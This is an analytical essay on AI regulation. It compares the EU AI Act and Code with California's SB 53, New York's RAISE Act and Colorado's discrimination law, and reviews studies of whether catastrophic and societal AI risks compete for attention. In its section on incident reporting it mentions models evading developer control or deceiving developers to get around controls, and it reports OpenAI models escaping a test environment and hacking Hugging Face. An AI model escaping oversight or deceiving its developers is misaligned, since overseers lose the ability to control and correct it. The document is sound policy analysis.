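The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not put a system on the EU market to make such content, or offer one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The second prohibition matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, which can produce these images even though it wasn't designed to. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. A company that breaches the Act's prohibitions can be fined up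 to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The maximum fine for breaching the systemic-risk duty is 3 per cent or €15 million.

The ban is much simpler to apply than either systemic-risk duty. A regulator can ask whether the system makes these images and what the company did to prevent it, without having to count users, measure training compute or decide whether a harm is specific to the most advanced models.

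Vergnolle doubts that new legislation was the best response when the Commission had yet to enforce the rules it already had. That criticism is persuasive for Grok on X, which the DSA clearly covered, but weaker for the many small services outside the DSA's strictest rules. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while many of the other cases involved links to nudification tools or search results that remained after a site was no longer online. Most of the harm was on small sites, often based outside the EU.

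Those sites will also be the hardest to reach under the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, and *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Shultz and colleagues also want to give duties to payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, which many of these sites need to operate.

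A ban suits this harm because there is almost no legitimate reason to offer a tool that undresses real people without their consent, and anyone can see when a system has done it. Discrimination in hiring is harder to detect. EU law already forbids it, but nobody can tell from a single rejection whether recruitment software treats one group of applicants less fairly than another. Somebody has to test the software across many applicants before the prohibition can have much effect.

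## American laws limited to catastrophic risk

California and New York each passed a law limited to catastrophic risk, while Colorado passed a separate law against discrimination by AI systems. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado legislators replaced theirs in May 2026, before it took effect, and dropped the requirement that companies prevent discrimination. So far, this separation has left the law on discrimination weaker than the laws on catastrophic risk. But Colorado's original law also covered far more businesses than the other two, which may have contributed to its replacement as much as its subject did.

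### The definition of catastrophic risk

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models (the usual American term for general-purpose AI models) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It puts most duties on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

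A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
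- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a risk has to meet both the numerical threshold and the condition about the model's conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if either were enough, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

New York's amended law uses the same definition. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's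 thresholds and its three kinds of conduct.

### Three harms under the definition

Suppose biased recruitment software built on a frontier model wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants, and each loses $20,000 in pay. The losses total $2 billion, but the risk is not catastrophic under either law. The losses come from many separate decisions, and lost pay may not count as property damage. Ranking applicants is also not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, so lowering the damage threshold would not bring biased hiring within it.

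Suppose a campaign uses a frontier model to send ten million voters personalised lies about where to vote. The American definition of catastrophic risk would not cover this, because nobody dies, no property is damaged, and people are directing the model. Even if the model ran the campaign alone, lying to voters is not one of the listed crimes. The definition includes "theft by false pretense", but that means tricking people out of money or property. An autonomous attack on voting machines would count as a cyberattack, but it would still have to injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The American definition is therefore narrower than even the EU Code's mandatory list, which includes harmful manipulation.

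A model that could help a novice produce and spread a deadly pathogen fits the definition, and the developer must consider the risk before anyone attempts an attack. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so a model that repeats a textbook is exempt, but one that works out why a particular experiment failed probably is not. An attack that could injure only 30 people falls below the threshold unless it also causes enormous property damage.

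### What developers must do

Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess their models, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. Developers must follow the framework and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of its catastrophic risks.

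Neither law sets an acceptable level of risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch" because developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can set lenient thresholds and still comply, whereas a signatory to the EU Code may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

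| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who manage the most serious risks | No section on whistleblowers |
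| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers must report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a death or injury from loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights, even if only one person is hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must also report it when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

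California's law on catastrophic AI risk may not require developers to report a model's escape if it harms nobody. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI's duty to report the incident under this law would probably have depended on whether the models had deceived the company.

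SB 53's whistleblower rules are similarly narrow. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, which leaves out many external testers. An earlier version of the RAISE Act protected both employees and contractors. SB 53's rules don't protect an employee who reports that a model discriminates, although California's general whistleblower law still protects people who report illegal conduct.

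### Why legislators chose catastrophe alone

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group, and legislators cited its report in the findings of SB 53.

The Assembly committee gave the clearest reason for the new bill's scope, relying on the report's idea of "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology, such as a search engine. In the committee's view, each of the three kinds of conduct had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. The EU drafters had reasoned similarly when they kept only risks "specific to" advanced capabilities. But the committee did not apply the marginal-risk test to discrimination, so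 it never established that frontier models add little to that harm.

The working group's report gives less support to a law limited to catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) placed bias and privacy violations among the risks with "clear and established evidence of harm", and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those with unclear but growing evidence. Legislators choosing risks by the strength of the evidence would therefore have addressed bias first. The report did not endorse any bill, but it suggested that some rules could cover models according to their downstream impact, including their use in hiring or in deciding who receives benefits.

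Bommasani and colleagues noted that the evidence on two catastrophic hazards, CBRN weapons and loss of control, had grown between their draft in March 2025 and their final version in June. They cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. This evidence supports acting early on AI that could help people make weapons, but it is no reason to leave out discrimination.

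The report's best argument for a narrow law concerns incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues warned that overly broad criteria "risk drowning signal in noise", which is a version of the dilution claim applied to the people who read incident reports. They advised governments to start with a tightly defined set of harms and then revise the criteria. But SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on which models and developers to cover, not on which harms. From 2028, New York's new office can recommend any change to the law in its annual reports.

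Newsom's veto message had also criticised SB 1047 because its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. SB 53's requirements don't depend on these factors either, but Newsom signed it. The main change was that SB 53 requires developers to disclose their practices instead of meeting stricter safety requirements, so the burden on companies seems to have mattered more to him than the harms the bills left out.

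Legislators were addressing other AI risks in separate legislation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that the state enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the same session. Nationwide, most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. In his statement, SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, emphasised that safety "does not stifle success" and gave no reason for excluding societal harms.

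### Rights groups and companies on the narrow scope

Several groups that work on rights supported SB 53, including CAIDP, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and the state's federation of labour unions. CAIDP had called it "unacceptable" for the EU Code to treat rights risks as optional. It could consistently hold both positions, because the EU drafters had removed discrimination from a list that already included it, while SB 53 added a protection without removing another. The committee listed these groups as supporters but did not print their letters, so their support does not show that they preferred a law limited to catastrophic risk.

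The committee printed only one supporting letter, from Anthropic. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, as DeepSeek had shown, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. The excerpts from their letter contain no objection to the bill's omission of societal harms. Covering those harms would have meant more work for their members.

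### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the most ambitious American attempt to regulate the societal harms of AI. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it also required annual impact assessments. An employer using hiring software and the company that made the software would each have had duties.

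Colorado legislators first delayed the start of the state's AI Act from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. The law also faced a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. On 14 May, before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and in the EU's agreement that month to delay parts of its own AI Act.

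Colorado's new law covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. It keeps requirements on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

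These changes remove the impact assessments, the part of the law most useful against hidden bias. The assessments would have made companies look in advance for patterns of bias across many applicants. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant can ask for a human review, but one review is unlikely to reveal such a pattern.

The replacement for Colorado's AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). That is eleven months after the original act was first due to take effect, and the replacement requires much less.

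### Federal pressure on state laws

Federal action also threatens the laws on catastrophic risk. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

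In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would block some state AI laws for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

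That draft would clearly target SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but a federal duty on catastrophic risk would partly replace them. Colorado's new law might survive, since it concerns how people use AI in decisions. However, states probably could not require model developers to test for bias, and the federal duty as described would not require it either, so the gap in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would become national.

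Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Whether separation left discrimination worse protected

The outcome supports the case against separate regimes. After the amendments, large developers in California and New York must still explain how they assess catastrophic risks in advance, while companies in Colorado no longer have to assess discrimination. Legislators could weaken the discrimination law without changing protections against biological weapons, so people worried mainly about catastrophe had little reason to defend it.

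But legislators weakened the laws on catastrophe too. They removed SB 53's independent audits and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York also lowered its maximum penalties, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Putting everything into one statute doesn't guarantee that it will all stay intact either, since EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules but left its duties on models in place.

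The number of businesses affected may explain the resistance to Colorado's original law more than its subject does. SB 53 binds a small group of frontier developers, several of which already published documents similar to those it requires. Colorado's original law would have covered employers and other ordinary businesses with little experience of testing software. A law requiring thousands of businesses to prepare for a catastrophe would probably have met similar resistance.

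Supporters of separation can also argue that a combined bill would have failed. SB 53 passed the state senate by 37 votes to 0, and adding a duty like Colorado's might have reduced that support. This argument is plausible for a broad duty to prevent discrimination, but much less so for a small addition, such as requiring the same large developers to publish the results of a few standard bias tests without placing any duty on employers. Nobody tried this in SB 53, so the American experience provides little evidence about whether a modest combined law could have passed.

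### The same rights risk in Europe and America

Suppose a large developer finds that its new frontier model ranks job applicants lower when they have names common in a minority group. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must consider this risk, and if it identifies the risk as systemic, it must test for it and limit it. It may have to report serious breaches of fundamental rights whether or not it identifies the risk as systemic.

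SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require the developer to assess this bias, publish anything about it or report the harm. Their bans on misleading statements cover only catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's own framework. Colorado's new law may impose duties on the maker of the hiring software and the employer, but those duties will apply to the model's developer only if its model counts as decision-making technology. Despite its gaps, the EU's conditional duty therefore requires more of the developer than any of these three state laws.

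The narrower American definition will also shape how companies apply the broader European one if the AI Office accepts California's figures as a general measure of what is systemic. OpenAI's joint framework for Europe and California already includes those figures in its definition of systemic risk.

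## Studies of whether one kind of risk displaces the other

No published study has measured whether a duty to address societal harms weakens a company's work on catastrophic hazards, or whether a duty limited to catastrophe weakens its work on societal harms. Researchers have instead studied public opinion, academic papers, test questions and company reports. They found that attention is unevenly divided, but they found no good evidence that attention to one kind of risk caused neglect of the other.

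### The conditions for dilution and crowding out

Dilution is a serious problem only if a company's budget for risk work is fixed and its work on one risk helps little with the others. Suppose a company has a team of 40. Sixteen people build shared tools, such as testing software and a system for recording incidents. The other 24 are specialists, six on each of the Code's four specified systemic risks.

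If four more risks became mandatory and the company hired no more specialists, each risk would have three specialists instead of six, perhaps too few to run a proper uplift study. If the duty covered all 13 categories in the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, each would have fewer than two.

If the duty requires the company to keep six specialists on every risk, the team grows from 40 to 64 people. It doesn't double because the same 16 people build tools for all eight risks. The company pays for 24 more people, but nobody leaves the work on weapons.

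Sharing tools also limits the damage when the company does not hire. The number of people working on each risk falls from 22 (six specialists and 16 toolmakers) to 19, or by about 14 per cent. If there were no shared tools and all 40 people were specialists, it would fall from ten to five. In practice, tools will not suit every risk equally well. If half of them were useless for the new risks, the company would need eight more toolmakers, bringing the team to 72.

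Catastrophic hazards crowd out societal harms only if attention is limited and the attention they gain is taken from societal harms. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about discrimination and privacy. If it gives four of them to loss of control, six remain for societal harms. If alarm about loss of control instead leads the committee to add four hearings, or to replace four about broadband, it still holds ten on societal harms.

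*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks a common version of the crowding-out argument into steps. The argument is that talk of existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) increases hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and lets companies turn public debate towards the future. Each step requires evidence that the effect occurs, that talk of existential risk causes it, and that it takes attention from present harms. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from those harms, but companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

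### Existential-risk headlines and public concern

The most direct test of whether one kind of risk displaces the other concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

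One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Another group read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In Studies 1 and 3 they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. In Studies 2 and 3 they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. If existential-risk headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should fall. The table shows how those ratings changed. In the table, "significant" means the result is unlikely to be due to chance, after a correction for the many hypotheses the researchers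 tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, Study 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, Study 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability, Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, Study 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, Study 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
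| Impact, Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a five-point scale. But six of the seven effects on ratings of immediate harms were also positive, and participants in Study 3 still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is in the direction the crowding-out claim predicts. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, although it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with Study 3's results. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone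 in Study 3 was American, so a difference between the countries could still explain why the results differ.

The experiments also could not show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read only five headlines. And the rating scale let participants give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a company has to choose between them when it assigns an evaluator full-time.

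In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

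Public concern is weak evidence of how institutions will act, because legislators also listen to companies and campaigners, and regulators react to incidents. American survey participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, yet California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk while Colorado weakened its law on discrimination. Those decisions had several causes, but nobody could have predicted them from the ratings.

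### Growth in safety and ethics research

Academic papers are a better measure of where specialists spend their time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. "Safety" papers dealt with controlling, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" papers dealt with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

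The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers. Ethics papers almost quadrupled over the same period, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025.

Silva concludes that safety has overshadowed ethics. The growth rates fit that description, but they do not show that safety research took researchers away from ethics. Without the boom in safety, ethics might have grown faster, or it might have grown more slowly because fewer people would have been interested in AI's risks.

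"Safety" in this count also differs greatly from "catastrophic hazards". Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, deception by models or ways to control models. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. Many of these methods could help with both kinds of harm. For example, a technique that shows why a model refused a request might also show why it rejected a job applicant.

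Silva found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. The count covered only abstracts, and some papers may discuss such harm only in the main text.

Other studies also find that AI safety and AI ethics researchers share methods but mostly work separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and found that both fields work on auditing, explaining models' decisions, improving benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and attacking models to find their weaknesses. Yet 95.4 per cent of the papers did not engage with the other field's concerns in any depth. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted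 for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

The invented team of 40 could therefore realistically share tools, but the company would have to organise the sharing. It could not simply move a biosecurity specialist to hiring discrimination, which limits the savings from combining the work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on ethics and bias was far more prominent in academic research than in corporate research, measured by citations. A company required to test for bias could therefore hire or consult university researchers who would never have worked on its tests for weapons risks.

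### Whether the same safeguards work for both kinds

A November 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues is the best evidence on how much of providers' work could address both societal harms and catastrophic hazards. They invited 303 experts, and 76 completed it. Each rated how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

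Eight measures stood out in both exercises. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of experts who agreed that each measure would be effective, across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Range of agreement |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Having outsiders check how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
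| Having outsiders audit the model before release | 62–87% |
| Governance structures focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Red lines set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

At least half the experts supported all eight measures for every kind of risk, including bias. The five with the most consistent support are mainly ways to find problems and tell others about them. It makes sense that support for red lines and filters varied more across risks, since a filter can block a request for a nerve-agent recipe more easily than it can recognise a single unfair rejection.

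Some experts raised similar doubts in their comments. They thought safety drills were useful for sudden emergencies but less useful for slow harms such as bias, and warned that outside audits might miss biases and risks that develop gradually.

The survey supports using the same procedure for both kinds of risk more than it supports using the same tests. One reporting system can handle both a security breach and a case of discrimination, but an auditor who can judge a pathogen test may know nothing about employment law. The survey also doesn't show that both kinds of risk belong under one duty, because legislators could put the same audit requirement in two separate laws. The main benefit of a single law would be that companies wouldn't have to run two reporting systems and two sets of audits.

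The survey's sample and instructions also limit the conclusions. About 14 of the 76 respondents specialised in discrimination, but all 76 rated the measures for bias. Only 7.9 per cent worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, carried out well and overseen by a competent regulator, and did not ask them to weigh the costs. Dilution is a problem of limited money and staff, so a survey that sets those limits aside cannot show whether it would happen.

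### Many questions about bias, few about losing control

Evidence from benchmarks suggests a different imbalance. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. Major developers use most of these benchmarks in their public reports. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the language model whose labels best matched theirs was used to label the rest. A question could count towards several categories.

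| Category in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

About 29 per cent of the questions tested for bias, and none tested for three capabilities central to loss of control. Prandi and colleagues make a dilution claim, writing that the popular categories, which also include unreliable performance, crowd out "the evaluation of other critical risk factors".

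However, the number of questions is a poor measure of effort. A computer can run thousands of multiple-choice questions in an afternoon, whereas an uplift study may keep volunteers in a laboratory for weeks. It is also hard to use multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would evade supervision. The gap may therefore reflect the benchmarks' format rather than a decision to study bias instead.

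The choice of benchmarks also exaggerates the gap. The researchers list SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic used, among the tests used by major developers, but left it out of the six benchmarks. They also excluded coding tests and the confidential evaluations that companies commission from groups such as METR. The zeros therefore cover only six public question sets.

The large totals are also less impressive than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from a general-knowledge test, where any wrong answer can count as a hallucination. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96 per cent of the bias questions. It tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, which is useful but quite different from testing how a model ranks job applications. The paper's tables give two totals for bias, 56,249 and 55,831, but the difference is too small to matter.

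A basic bias test already exists, which is the most useful result for the dispute over the Code, although realistic hiring tests in several languages would cost more. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that benchmarks for the Code's four specified risks are emerging but still in development. It recommends reserving the most rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for models whose capabilities pass a threshold, which would save staff time on less capable models. A regulator could treat bias the same way, requiring a cheap test first and a detailed study only after a poor result.

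### Why companies report less about bias

Although bias tests are widely available, companies publish little about the results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models. They scored each report's coverage of a subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand properly). The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. Meta, for example, described bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release.

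The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave political and reputational reasons for this decline. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies avoided publishing environmental figures because they did not want to look bad. Companies were also writing their first frameworks for catastrophic risk during the same years, which makes the decline look like crowding out, but these pressures could have reduced reporting on bias even without any concern about catastrophic risk.

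One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, if they affect business figures, or "if regulation forces us". The study had only ten interviews, so this is suggestive, not conclusive. But it is consistent with what happened under the Code, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all listed manipulation after that became mandatory and none listed discrimination. If it is generally true, a specific requirement to test for bias could greatly increase bias testing, which would change little if a duty simply left out catastrophic hazards.

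The bias score rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, when the Code appeared and the AI Act's duties on models began to apply. That quarter included only 11 models, so the rise may be due to which companies released models then. The scores also measure only what companies disclose, so a company that tests for bias but publishes nothing scores zero. Reuel and colleagues left biosecurity evaluations out of their data, so they could not check whether reporting on weapons improved as reporting on bias declined.

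### The missing figures on staff and money

Across these studies, which kind of risk gets more attention depends on the measure. Safety papers now outnumber ethics papers, but questions about bias far outnumber questions about loss of control. The studies of research and the expert survey both found that some work, particularly auditing, is useful for both kinds of risk.

None of these studies measures how many people, how much money or how much computing power a company or regulator devotes to each risk, or compares the quality of a company's tests for weapons risks before and after it takes on another risk. Such research could start with Nvidia and Cohere. Silva reports that Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an ethics committee, and that Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use. Nobody has published a study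 of whether either company's work on catastrophic hazards suffered as a result.

A proper study would follow the same companies through a change in the mandatory list. Researchers would record the staff and computing power assigned to each risk before the change and a year after it, and have outside experts grade the companies' tests without knowing which year they came from. They would also need a comparison group of companies that the change did not affect, because AI companies have been growing so quickly that their safety teams might expand anyway.

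Companies added harmful manipulation to their frameworks in 2025 and 2026. This would have been a good opportunity to study whether work on one kind of risk displaces work on the other, but no company published staff figures from before the change.
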